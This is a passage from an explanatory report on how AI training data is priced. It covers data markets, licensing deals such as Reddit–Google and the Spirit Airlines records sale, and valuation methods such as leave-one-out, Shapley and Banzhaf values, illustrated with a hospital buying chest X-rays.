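# Pricing Training Data by Its Contribution to Model Performance

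## What is bought and sold in a market for training data?

Training data are the examples that a computer uses to fit a machine-learning model, such as photographs labelled with the objects in them, sentences paired with their translations, or X-ray images with doctors' diagnoses. Companies, hospitals and AI laboratories collect much of this data themselves and buy some from others. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) defines a data market as any mechanism that brings buyers and sellers together, directly or through an intermediary, to exchange datasets or things derived from them, such as trained models.

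There is no settled way to price training data. Coyle and Manley (2024) reviewed the empirical methods for valuing data in *What is the value of data?* and found no consensus about which method to apply to which kind of data or for which purpose. In one family of proposals, a model is trained with and without the dataset, and the price depends on how much better the model performs with it. Researchers call this measurement data valuation, which means assigning a number to a record or a dataset for how much it helps a model trained on it.

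### A hospital goes shopping for X-rays

Suppose a hospital wants software that flags likely pneumonia on chest X-rays. It has a few thousand images, each labelled as pneumonia or no pneumonia, and a second hospital offers to sell it forty thousand more. During training, a program runs through the labelled images and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. A model can in effect memorise those images and still do badly on new patients, so developers keep some labelled images out of training and test the model on them.

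Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did this with real hospitals in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They divided the patients of two hospital systems into 70% for training, 10% for choosing the model's settings and 20% for the final test, with each patient in only one group. Most of the field calls the 10% a validation set and the 20% a test set, but writers on data pricing tend to merge the two roles. *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2022), for instance, uses the buyer's own test cases as the validation set. In that literature, a validation set is a collection of labelled cases held back from training and used to score the model.

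The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-back cases that the model gets right. A utility function assigns a score to a training set by training a model on it in a fixed way and testing the model on the held-back cases.

Accuracy is a misleading measure when a disease is rare. In the study by Zech and colleagues, 1.0% of the X-rays from one site, the Indiana University network, showed pneumonia, so a program that always answered "no" would be 99% accurate there. Zech and colleagues instead used the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

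Any such score applies to a particular mix of cases, which statisticians call a distribution. The mix includes how old the patients are, which scanners took the pictures, and how many of the patients are ill. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. In 2018, a model trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on NIH patients. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review in which 81% of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology were also less accurate on outside data.

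Cases from a different mix than the training or validation data are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. The mix can change in several ways, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the standard definitions. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct answer does not, so p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. For example, the hospital buys a new scanner or takes in older patients, but a radiologist would still give any particular image the same diagnosis. Under concept shift, p(y|x) changes and p(x) stays the same. The same image now deserves a different label, perhaps because doctors have redrawn the line between pneumonia and a milder infection. Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, like the difference between Mount Sinai and the NIH.

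### Cost, effect, willingness to pay, price

Discussions of what data is "worth" often confuse four quantities, which made-up figures for the hospital can illustrate. The seller's cost is the $200,000 it spent on radiologists' time to label the images and on staff to remove patients' names. The extra images raise the accuracy of the buyer's model on held-back cases from 86% to 89%. This gain is the data's effect on the model, and it is measured in percentage points, not dollars. The buyer estimates that each point will save it $30,000 in repeat readings and missed cases, so the data's value to the buyer, the most it would pay, is $90,000. The price is the amount the buyer pays, say $70,000.

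Knowing one of these figures does not give you the others. The seller's cost is more than this buyer would pay, but the sale is still worthwhile because the seller has already spent the money and can recover it by selling to three such buyers. A clinic with a small X-ray department might gain the same three points from the same images but not find them worth $10,000 each.

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018), a mathematical model of a market for training data, separates the quality of the buyer's predictions, what that quality is worth to the buyer, the buyer's bid, and the price. G is the quality of the predictions on a scale from 0 to 1, and μ is what a unit of G is worth to the buyer, so the buyer's value is μ × G. In their example, a logistics company that forecasts demand for its stock might offer $1,000 for each percentage point of improvement. This offer is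 the bid, and a strategic buyer may bid less than μ. The marketplace sets the price separately.

Two assumptions in this model affect everything built on it. The first is that the buyer values accuracy rather than any particular dataset, which fits a hospital that doesn't know whose X-rays it needs but knows how much harm a missed pneumonia does. The second is that value rises linearly with G. This may not suit a hospital that considers software worthless until doctors trust it and worth a great deal soon after. Agarwal and colleagues reply that G itself can be defined to include such a curve. For a yes-or-no question with equal numbers of each answer, they rescale accuracy so that 50%, which guessing achieves, counts as 0 and 100% counts as 1. This approach works in theory, but someone still has to know the shape of the curve.

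### A good that does not run out

Data is what economists call a nonrival good, meaning that one firm's use of it leaves no less for others. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, contrast a kilogram of rice, which only one person can eat, with a collection of a million labelled images, which any number of firms can use at the same time. In another of their examples, software for diagnosing skin cancer would improve if every developer could train on the images of all patients in the country, but each hospital may gain too little from selling its images to make that happen. Owners can still keep others out by encrypting their data, and a firm that fears new competitors may prefer not to sell.

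Data costs little to copy, which makes the usual ways of finding a price less effective. An auction works for an advertising slot because only one bidder can have it. *Data Market Platforms* (2020) points out that every bidder can have a copy of the data, so buyers who know this will bid low and expect to get it anyway. The seller could promise to make only a few copies, such as five, but may earn less by doing so.

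A firm's advantage from a dataset shrinks once a competitor owns the same data, which Zhang and colleagues class as a negative externality. Supposedly inexhaustible data can also become less useful over time. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists ageing, deliberate poisoning and the leaking of test questions into training sets among the causes.

It is hard to put a single figure on a dataset because its worth depends on what else the buyer trains on. Adding data can even make a model worse. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When More is Less*, using public chest X-ray collections from four hospitals and nine diagnostic labels. They trained one model on images from one hospital and another on those images plus a second hospital's, then tested both on held-out cases from the two hospitals. They split the cases into ill and healthy at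 each hospital and measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. The added data lowered it in 43% of settings, even though the new images came from a hospital included in the test.

They attribute the drop to a shortcut. Images carry traces of the scanner and the site, so when a disease is much more common at one hospital than the other, a model can do well on most cases by identifying the hospital and predicting the disease from that. This helps with sick patients at the hospital where the disease is common and healthy patients at the other, but hurts with everyone else. Accuracy changed in this pattern in 37 of the 47 settings where the score fell. The effect also varied by disease, with extra data almost always helping with enlarged hearts and seldom with pneumonia.

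Worst-group accuracy is a strict measure, and a more lenient one could have made some of those purchases look good. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia model on Mount Sinai and NIH images together, and it reached an AUC of 0.931 on a mixture of the two. But ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at a single X-ray, reached 0.861. On Mount Sinai patients, the pooled model got 0.805, against 0.802 for the model trained only on Mount Sinai images. On NIH patients, it got 0.733, against 0.750 for the model trained only on NIH images. A buyer who paid for the jump to 0.931 would have paid largely for a difference between the hospitals, because pneumonia was much more common at one than at the other.

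### Why cost and income are poor guides

*DaDaDa* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of listings from nine data marketplaces, reviews the three standard ways appraisers price an asset. The cost approach values an asset at what it would cost to replace or reproduce. Collecting and labelling a dataset again is expensive, while copying the file costs almost nothing, and neither figure is a sensible price. Zhang and colleagues note that if sellers compete, prices drift towards the cost of copying and nobody recovers the original outlay.

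Statisticians do value data at cost, but for a different purpose. The Eurostat-IMF task team's *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts*, which accompanies the 2025 revision of the international rules behind GDP figures, tells countries to add up the labour costs of producing data for in-house use and apply a mark-up for everything else. This lets countries compare their totals, but it gives bad labels and excellent ones the same value if the payroll was the same, so it does not help the hospital.

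The income approach values an asset by what it will earn. A building has one tenant at a time and a record of rents, but a dataset can be sold to many customers for unrelated uses, so Sun and colleagues regard its revenue as inherently unpredictable. They prefer the sales-comparison approach, which bases the price on what similar products sold for, although most listings in their catalogue are free or leave the price to negotiation. This approach also depends on earlier prices, so if the earlier sellers guessed, later prices will be based on those guesses.

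That leaves pricing by what the product is worth to the customer. Cong, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines*, call this the most popular strategy for data. It requires customers to have some idea of that worth, which they seldom have before they get the data.

### Who sells, and what they sell

The simplest sale needs only a seller and a buyer, but often a broker or platform matches them, collects the payment and passes it on. A broker might buy a clinic's archive and sell X-rays from it to the hospital that wants them. Theorists usually treat the platform as neutral and non-profit, as Cong and colleagues observe, though real brokers may keep part of the payment. Theorists also distinguish a sell-side marketplace, where one seller faces many buyers, from a buy-side marketplace, where one buyer draws on many sellers. The hospital is in a buy-side marketplace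 if it invites a dozen clinics to offer their images.

Marketplaces also differ in what the buyer receives, and Tian and colleagues sort them into three kinds. Data-based marketplaces, such as Dawex and Datarade, sell the dataset itself. The buyer has to take all of it, even if they want only one part, and the owner has little control over what happens to it afterward.

Query-based marketplaces keep the data and sell answers to questions about it. Google's BigQuery, a database service that charges by the query, is one example. The hospital might ask how many patients over seventy developed pneumonia after surgery, and pay only for that number. Sellers have to guard against arbitrage, in which a buyer derives an expensive product from cheaper ones. Zhang and colleagues imagine a seller who charges $100 for all records of people over 50 and $80 for all records of people over 30. A buyer who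 wants the first set can save $20 by buying the second and discarding the records they don't need. More important for this report, these services usually handle only simple questions and cannot train a model.

In a model-based marketplace, the platform trains the model. The hospital would receive a working pneumonia detector, or pay for the improvement in one, and the platform would divide the money among the clinics according to how much their images contributed, most often using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. The clinics cannot receive more than buyers will pay for the model. *Modern Data Pricing Models* (Miao, Peng and colleagues, 2023) explains the demand for all three products with the example of a property analyst. The analyst could buy a city's full sales records, but needs only one district's for a quarterly report. For a district still under construction, the analyst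 would rather have a model that predicts prices.

### A price by measurement

The hope is that model-based marketplaces can set an "objective" price by computing it from measured performance instead of leaving the parties to bargain. In the scheme of Agarwal and colleagues, the buyer brings a prediction task and states what a point of accuracy is worth. The platform selects data that the bid covers, fits a model, measures the gain, charges only for that gain and divides the revenue among the sellers. Neither side's patience or skill at haggling affects the price. Anyone who repeats the calculation with the same records, training method and test cases should get the same gain, apart from some variation caused by randomness in training.

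Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe a "translation gap" between the units in which researchers measure contribution, such as accuracy, and the units of economics. The buyer still has to supply the conversion, with a figure like the hospital's $30,000 a point. The market also needs cases for scoring the model. In a footnote, Agarwal and colleagues mention two possible sources, a test set held back in advance or the model's actual performance on cases that arrive later. A test set would give the hospital a price on the day of the sale, based on patients it has already treated. If the price depended on later cases, the hospital would have to use the software for some time before anyone knew what the X-rays had been worth.

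## How are datasets priced today?

Buyers of training data pay a fee for a whole collection, a rate per item or per hour, or a charge per use. No publicly known sale sets its price by measuring how much the data improves a model. The evidence comes from public price lists and from the few private contracts whose terms have appeared in the press or a company filing. Agarwal and colleagues have proposed a marketplace that charges for measured accuracy, but Sun and colleagues note that nobody has checked such designs against prices in working marketplaces.

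### What the buyer pays for

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas sort known deals by how the buyer pays. Large companies mostly use aggregate licensing, a fixed fee for access to an archive or a feed for a set time. The owner can usually license the same material to others. With per-unit pricing, the buyer pays for each book, song or minute of video. Service-based pricing covers work on data that already exists, such as labelling. With commissioning, the buyer pays for data that does not exist yet, and platforms usually bill it like consulting, with an hourly rate for the experts and a markup for finding them and checking their work. The last group is free public collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

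| How the price is quoted | Example | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee for several years | News Corp's archive, to OpenAI (2024) | over $250 million for five years |
| Yearly fee | Reddit's posts, to Google (2024) | about $60 million a year |
| Per book | HarperCollins non-fiction, to Microsoft (2024) | $5,000 a title |
| Per image | Freepik stock pictures, to unnamed AI firms (2024) | 2 to 4 cents |
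| Per minute | Unpublished video, to OpenAI and Meta (2025) | $1 to $4 |
| Per hour | Experts hired through the platform Mercor | hourly rate plus markup |
| Per use | Marketplace downloads and queries | mostly $0.01 to $100 |

The last row comes from Sun and colleagues and the others from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also treat tokens, the word fragments that language models process, as a unit of exchange. But their example is the fee customers pay to run a model, and none of the 24 deals they itemise is for training text sold by the token.

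A unit price for one kind of data is of little use for another. At Freepik's rate, the second hospital would get between $800 and $1,600 for the forty thousand X-rays in the earlier example, although they were worth $90,000 to the buyer. A flat rate also ignores differences between items of the same kind. HarperCollins and the author split $5,000 for a title whether the model learns a great deal from it or nothing new.

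### Asking prices in nine marketplaces

Sun and colleagues surveyed 60 data marketplaces and built their DaDaDa catalogue from nine of them: Datarade, AWS Data Exchange, Snowflake, Databricks and five Chinese exchanges. It lists 16,147 products, of which 6,706 are free and 4,510 require the buyer to negotiate, so only about 30% have a stated price above zero. Sellers on the Zhejiang exchange post prices for nearly all their products, while those on the Shanghai exchange and Databricks post no prices. The largest categories are financial data and retail, location and marketing data. Companies probably buy much of this data for purposes other than training models.

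When a dataset has a price, a one-off purchase usually costs between $10 and $10,000, and a one-year subscription usually costs between $100 and $100,000. Sun and colleagues attribute the higher subscription prices to the regular updates subscribers receive.

They then tested how well a listing's features predict its price. They used a language model to convert each title and description into numbers, then added the category, the countries covered, how often the seller updates the data, how the buyer pays and, where available, the number of records, the file size and the number of columns. They removed the names of the seller and the marketplace. The researchers trained several standard prediction models on four-fifths of the listings and used them to estimate prices for the remaining fifth, repeating this until every listing had been in the test group once. Because prices run from cents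 to many thousands of dollars, the models predicted the logarithm of the price.

The best program had an R² of 0.833, so it explained about 83% of the variation in log prices. Its average error was 0.805 on the log scale. If the logarithms are natural, a typical estimate is off by a factor of about 2.2, so the program might price a dataset listed at $1,000 at either $450 or $2,200. Such estimates are accurate enough to catch a tenfold pricing error but too rough to settle a negotiation.

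Some of that 83% is easy to achieve, because the strongest predictor was how the buyer pays. Anyone who knows whether a price covers a single query or a year's subscription can make a fair guess at the price. To see what mattered within each payment type, Sun and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features behind it. The written description had the most influence in every type. For subscriptions, it had about seven times the influence of geographic coverage, the next most influential feature. For products sold per use, the number of columns had about half the influence of the description. The number of records reached the top three only for one-off purchases, where it had about a sixteenth of the description's influence. Dataset size may matter more than this suggests, because many sellers do not disclose it and Sun and colleagues filled the gaps with default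 values.

The estimates were much less accurate in an unfamiliar marketplace. When the programs learned from eight marketplaces and estimated prices on Snowflake, one of them, gradient boosting, had an R² of 0.741 and was typically off by a factor of 4.5. Sun and colleagues report a slightly higher R² of 0.744 for XGBoost, but the squared error they give is too large to be consistent with that R² on the same listings. One reason for the drop may be that some sellers list many similar products. Techsalerator alone has 644, and in the first test a program could learn from some of a seller's listings and then be tested on others that were almost the same.

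These are all asking prices. A $50,000 dataset that nobody has bought counts the same in DaDaDa as one with a hundred customers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the listings also leave out private discounts, bundles and special terms for large companies. A new seller can use a program trained on these listings to estimate what others ask for similar products, but not to find out whether anyone pays that price or whether the data improves a model.

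### The large licences

Large buyers usually negotiate in private. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found 78 deals, made between 2020 and 2025, in announcements, company filings and news reports. In February 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. That May, OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Times*, more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year for training and for summaries read out by Alexa.

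Credits make the News Corp figure hard to interpret. They cost OpenAI less than their list price to provide, and they are worth that price to News Corp only if it would otherwise have bought the same services. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that once a publisher builds such services into its business, it will find it expensive to leave the provider.

Several of the 24 itemised entries are not prices for data. One is Salesforce's purchase of Informatica, a software company, for about $8 billion, and another is the annual revenue of the satellite company Planet Labs. A third is the September 2025 settlement in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for using their books without permission. This comes to about $3,000 a book, but it isn't comparable to HarperCollins's $5,000 for permission to train on its books, because Anthropic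 paid to end a lawsuit and had to delete the data. A settlement's size depends on what each side expects to happen in court.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas caption a diagram of the 78 deals as showing "a relatively concentrated market", but their abstract refers to "persistent market fragmentation". Both descriptions may be true if a few companies do most of the buying and negotiate each contract from scratch. The paper does not give any buyer's share of the total. OpenAI is a named buyer in five of the 24 itemised deals, more than any other company, but several entries name no buyer. Public lists probably make the market look more concentrated than it is, because journalists are more likely to report a purchase by OpenAI than one by a small firm.

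### From training to answers

Rob Kelly, a podcast host who once ran licensing for a magazine publisher, keeps a more recent list of deals for published content. It had 99 deals by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Kelly says the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, while training is now the emphasis in 40% to 50% of deals. A contract can include training without emphasising it, so the decline may be smaller than it appears.

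More of the money now pays for the use of articles in chatbot answers. When someone asks a chatbot about yesterday's election, the system can look up a news story and summarise it, even if the model never trained on that story. This use is easier to charge for because a company can count how often its chatbot draws on a publisher's articles, whereas it cannot easily tell how much one article contributed to a model trained on billions of pages.

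Some of these deals compensate publishers partly by sending them customers. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, has an agreement with OpenAI that puts a button for requesting a quote inside the chatbot's answer, so a person looking for a plumber may become a sales lead for Yelp. Kelly expects *The New York Times*, which sued OpenAI in 2023, to settle on similar terms and sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside answers. The value of such a deal depends on how many people click and buy, so it could be high even for a publisher whose articles did not improve the model.

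### The files of failed companies

AI developers have also begun to buy companies' internal records to train agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as answering customers or fixing software. The largest known sale followed the collapse of Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the airline's emails, chats and documents at a bankruptcy auction in August with a $10 million bid (Bomey, 2026, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*). Mercor made the next-highest bid, $7.5 million.

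An auction gives better evidence than an asking price because the bidders commit money. But Google only had to beat Mercor, so it might have been willing to pay more than $10 million. Constantin (2026), in *Spirit Airlines data*, reported that on top of the $10 million, Google pays the firm that removes personal details. That firm has to preserve the links between records so that, for example, an engineer's messages can still be matched to the repair they discuss.

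After the auction, Spirit's flight attendants' union objected to the sale, and Google agreed to exclude health records, drug-test results, disciplinary files and identity documents. A judge approved the sale on 17 November 2026 with the price unchanged at $10 million, according to Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*. A price per email means little here because the number of emails is uncertain. The figure in August was 100 million, but a court filing released in November put it at about 1.9 billion, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). Dividing the whole price by these counts gives ten cents and about half a cent per email, respectively.

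Smaller companies receive much less. Keelan Miskell, who closed a cryptocurrency startup in 2026, got about $25,000 for its code and expected another $15,000 or so for its chats and documents, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). The broker was SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports that the firm brokered nearly 100 deals over one year, which brought founders just over $1 million, an average of roughly $10,000 a deal.

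A company that is still doing well may get better offers. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Mercor offered the software startup Warmly up to $300,000 for its internal records eight days after Warmly announced its sale to a larger firm. Warmly's founder refused. The same report shows that the trade is growing quickly. Protege, which helps companies sell their data, had handled at least $100 million of deals in 2026 by mid-August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

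### What sets the price instead

The cost of making data affects its price most when the data does not exist yet. A laboratory that wants a thousand new physics problems has to pay physicists enough to write them, plus the platform's markup. For an existing archive, that money has already been spent, and the parties bargain over other things.

Exclusivity can raise a dataset's price because a buyer may pay extra to keep an archive away from competitors. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list the News Corp deal as exclusive and say that such terms earn a premium. They do not estimate its size, which would require comparing the price with that of a similar archive sold without the restriction. Free alternatives lower prices, since nobody will pay much for text that resembles what Common Crawl gives away.

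Bargaining power affects both the price and who receives it. A single author or photographer has too little material to interest a large laboratory, so publishers and platforms negotiate instead and often keep the money. Only seven of the 24 itemised deals clearly pay the people who made the material. At *Le Monde*, union pressure won journalists 25% of the revenue. Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers are worst placed, because the big ones have lawyers and the small ones mainly want readers to find them. Experience with licensing also helps. *The New York Times* had already licensed its content to Google for $100 million, and in Kelly's view it sued OpenAI quickly because it knew what that content was worth.

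Legal risk can raise the price of data even when the data stays the same. A licence saves a developer little if it can train on articles without permission, but the licence also works as insurance if a court might order the developer to pay damages. That risk grew in October 2026, when a US appeals court issued a copyright decision that Marcus (2026) described in *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?* as undermining the companies that build generative AI.

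Buyers care about quality, and some may privately test samples before making an offer. Nick Heiner, who leads purchases of company records at the data firm Surge AI, told *MIT Technology Review* that one company's chat history, if varied and deep, can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined. But this is his expert judgement of what will help a model, and no company has published a test comparing a model trained on such records with one trained on something else.

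## How can a dataset's contribution to a model be measured?

Every method of data valuation compares models trained with and without a dataset, or estimates the result of that comparison. Each training run costs money, so the methods differ in which comparisons they make and in how they avoid most of the training.

Let N be the set of all n datasets on offer, S any selection from it, and U(S) the utility function, the score of a model trained on S. The marginal contribution of dataset i to S is the change in the score when i joins S:

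U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)

Ghorbani and Zou (2019) stress in *What is your data worth?* that the measured contribution of data holds only for the training method, performance metric and other training data used in the calculation.

### Three clinics and a hospital

Suppose three clinics offer X-rays to the hospital. A and B independently collected equivalent images, and C's images show patients that the other two lack. U is the number of accuracy points gained over the hospital's present model, so buying nothing scores 0. Buying A, B or both gives 10 points. C alone gives 6, and C combined with A, B or both gives 14.

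The leave-one-out value is a dataset's marginal contribution to all the others together:

Leave-one-out(i) = U(N) − U(N without i)

If the hospital drops A, it still has B and C and still scores 14, so A's value is 0. B's value is 0 for the same reason. Dropping C lowers the score to 10, so C's value is 4. These values correctly describe what the hospital would lose by cancelling any one contract. But cancelling both A and B would lower the score by 8 points, even though their values add up to 0.

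The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of any joint effort, measures a dataset's contribution by adding the datasets one at a time. Each dataset's value is the change in model performance when it is added, averaged over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 4 |
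| B, A, C | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 |

The three values add up to 14, the whole gain. As a formula, where |S| is the number of datasets in S and the sum runs over every selection S that leaves out i:

Shapley(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)]

The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

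The Banzhaf value, which the lawyer John Banzhaf devised in the 1960s to measure voting power, gives every selection the same weight:

Banzhaf(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)]

Dataset A adds 10 points on its own, 0 when added to B, 8 when added to C, and 0 when added to B and C together, an average of 4.5. Dataset C adds 6 points on its own and 4 when added to A, B, or both, which also averages 4.5. B's average is 4.5 too, so the three averages total 13.5, half a point less than the actual gain of 14.

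Datasets A and B split the credit for what they have in common. The formulas would also split the credit if one clinic had listed its own images twice, which gives sellers a reason to list duplicates.

### What the axioms prove

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that, as Shapley proved, it is the only formula that satisfies four axioms. A dataset that never changes the score gets a value of zero (the null player axiom). Two datasets that always add the same amount to the score get the same value (symmetry). If the score is the sum of two scores, each dataset's value is the sum of its values under each (linearity), so its value for a whole validation set is the sum of its values for the individual cases. The values of all the datasets add up to the total gain (efficiency).

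Ghorbani and Zou incorrectly make the stronger claim that the three axioms other than efficiency are enough to determine the Shapley formula, up to a constant multiplier. Wang and Jia (2022) explain in *Data Banzhaf* that a family of formulas, which game theorists call semivalues, satisfies those three axioms. Leave-one-out and Banzhaf are both semivalues. In the clinics example, the leave-one-out values of 0, 0 and 4 treat A and B alike, and the same method would give nothing to a useless dataset. The values fail only on efficiency, because they add up to 4 points instead of 14.

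Whether Shapley values are preferable to the alternatives depends on whether the values need to add up to the total. Wang and Jia report the argument that they don't in machine learning, because accuracy doesn't have to be divided up like money and someone looking for bad records needs only the ranking. A platform that divides a buyer's payment among sellers does need shares that add up to the payment. It could rescale the Banzhaf values, giving each clinic a third, but rescaled values don't always satisfy linearity.

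The uniqueness proof also takes U as given, so a Shapley value computed on badly chosen test cases still satisfies all four axioms. The average includes collections the buyer would never train on, such as the images of a single small clinic. Ghorbani and Zou do not propose paying people exactly their Shapley value, and recommend it more for the insight it gives into the data.

### Sampling instead of trying every combination

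For n datasets, leave-one-out takes n + 1 trainings, one with everything and one without each dataset. Exact Shapley and Banzhaf values need a score for each of the 2ⁿ possible selections. Leaving aside the empty selection, this means seven trainings for three clinics and 4,095 for twelve. If the hospital wanted a value for each of 40,000 X-rays, the number of trainings would have more than 12,000 digits.

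Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the Shapley value from a random sample of orders, a procedure they call truncated Monte Carlo:

1. Train on all the data and note the score. Then shuffle the datasets into a random order.
2. Start from no data. Add the first dataset, train a model, and credit the dataset with the change in the score.
3. Add the next dataset, train again from scratch, and credit it with the further change. Continue down the order.
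4. Once the score comes within a set tolerance of the full-data score, stop training and credit every remaining dataset with zero.
5. Shuffle again and repeat. Each dataset's estimate is the average of its credits so far, and the procedure ends when the averages settle.

In the order A, C, B, the score reaches 14 after C, so the procedure gives B zero without training the model again. The tolerance has to be small. If it were 5 points, the procedure would stop after A in the order A, B, C, and C would get no credit for the 4 points it adds. Ghorbani and Zou set the tolerance by checking how much a fixed model's score changes when they redraw the test cases at random, since differences smaller than that mean little.

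On artificial datasets of 4 to 14 records, small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates had a correlation of 0.984 to 0.995 with the true Shapley values. For larger datasets, where the exact values are unknown, estimates from training on only the first quarter of each order had a rank correlation of around 0.8 with untruncated estimates. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.) A shortcut that needs less computation trains a single model along each order, updating it once per record. Its values had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.97 with the sampled ones, depending on the data and the model.

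### The experiments of 2019

The tests that made the Shapley value popular for data used small models. Ghorbani and Zou deliberately mislabeled some records in three training sets: 600 of 3,000 emails for a spam filter, 100 of 1,000 flower photographs, and 100 of 1,000 pictures of clothes. They then inspected the records in order of value, starting with the lowest. In all three cases, they found the wrong labels after the fewest inspections when they used Shapley values. Leave-one-out did reasonably well on the flowers, but on the emails and clothes it was about as good as inspecting records at random.

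In another experiment, they trained models to predict which patients in UK Biobank, a large British health database, would later develop breast or skin cancer. Each model was trained on 1,000 patients, half of whom went on to get the disease. Accuracy was 68.7% for breast cancer and 56.4% for skin cancer. It fell quickly when they removed the most valuable patients first and rose when they removed the least valuable first. They computed the values on one group of test patients and measured accuracy on another, so the improvement didn't come just from fitting the patients used to compute the values.

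They also valued whole sources, which is closer to what a market needs. UK Biobank gathered its data at 22 centres, and the data from Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the best predictor in the full data, but in Nottingham the patients who got colon cancer were about as old as those who didn't.

The centres' ranking depended heavily on the kind of model. Across ten cancers, the average rank correlation was 0.52 between logistic regression and random forests, two standard prediction methods, and 0.32 between logistic regression and a method that copies the answer of the most similar patients. The same centre could be among the best paid under one model and the worst paid under another. The removal experiments show that low-value records tend to be bad, which is useful for cleaning data. Setting prices also requires knowing whether a dataset with twice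 the value helps twice as much.

### When a second run gives a different ranking

Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce models with slightly different accuracy. One record among thousands may change accuracy by much less than this difference, in which case its measured contribution is mostly noise.

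Wang and Jia valued images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, five times, changing only the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Shapley, so the rankings from different runs were almost unrelated. Fewer than 10% of the images that one run ranked in the top half were there in every run. The average correlation for Banzhaf values was 0.856.

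A developer could reduce the noise by training several models on every selection and averaging their scores, but that multiplies an amount of computation that is already too large. Wang and Jia looked instead for the semivalue whose ranking is most robust to noise. They measured robustness by the safety margin, which is the smallest disturbance to the scores that could swap two datasets whose average marginal contributions differ by at least τ at every selection size. They proved that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of any semivalue. With 20 datasets, the margin is τ for leave-one-out, about 13τ for Shapley and 512τ for Banzhaf. These figures combine the errors in all of the roughly one million scores, and the Banzhaf value's advantage depends on measuring the noise this way. If the limit applied only to the error in each individual score, all three rankings would be safe up to an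 error of τ/2.

The Banzhaf value has the larger margin because it weights all selections equally, so no single training run matters much. Leave-one-out depends on a single pair of runs. The Shapley value gives each selection size the same total weight. Because there are few very small or very large selections, each of them gets a large weight, and an error in one passes almost entirely into the result.

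Equal weights also reduce the number of trainings needed for the estimate. The developer trains on random selections that include each dataset with a probability of one half, then estimates a dataset's value as the average score with it minus the average score without it. For the three clinics, the four selections with A average 12 points and the four without it average 7.5, which gives 4.5 again. The same eight scores give the values of B and C. For a given precision, the number of trainings therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of datasets, although halving the error still takes about four times as many trainings.

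A stable ranking can still be wrong. When Wang and Jia flipped a tenth of the labels in 13 datasets, Banzhaf values were the best at finding the errors in six of them and Shapley values in three. On a fraud-detection dataset, Shapley scored 0.65 and Banzhaf 0.47 on a scale that rewards both finding the wrong labels and avoiding false alarms. Banzhaf values also have a problem when used for pricing. Most possible selections contain about half of the datasets, so the Banzhaf value mainly describes what a dataset adds to half of the collection, while the buyer will probably train on all of it.

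### Keeping accounts during one training run

None of these procedures is practical for a language model. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and is tiny by current standards. One run took about four days on a single A100 chip, so a thousand retrainings would take about eleven years on the same chip.

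Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, trains the model once and assigns credit along the way. Training proceeds in many small steps. At each step the program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for them, which shows how the model's error, or loss, would change if each parameter moved slightly. It then moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If a training record and a validation case have gradients that point the same way, learning from the record also improves the model on the validation case. To a first approximation, the record's credit for one step is

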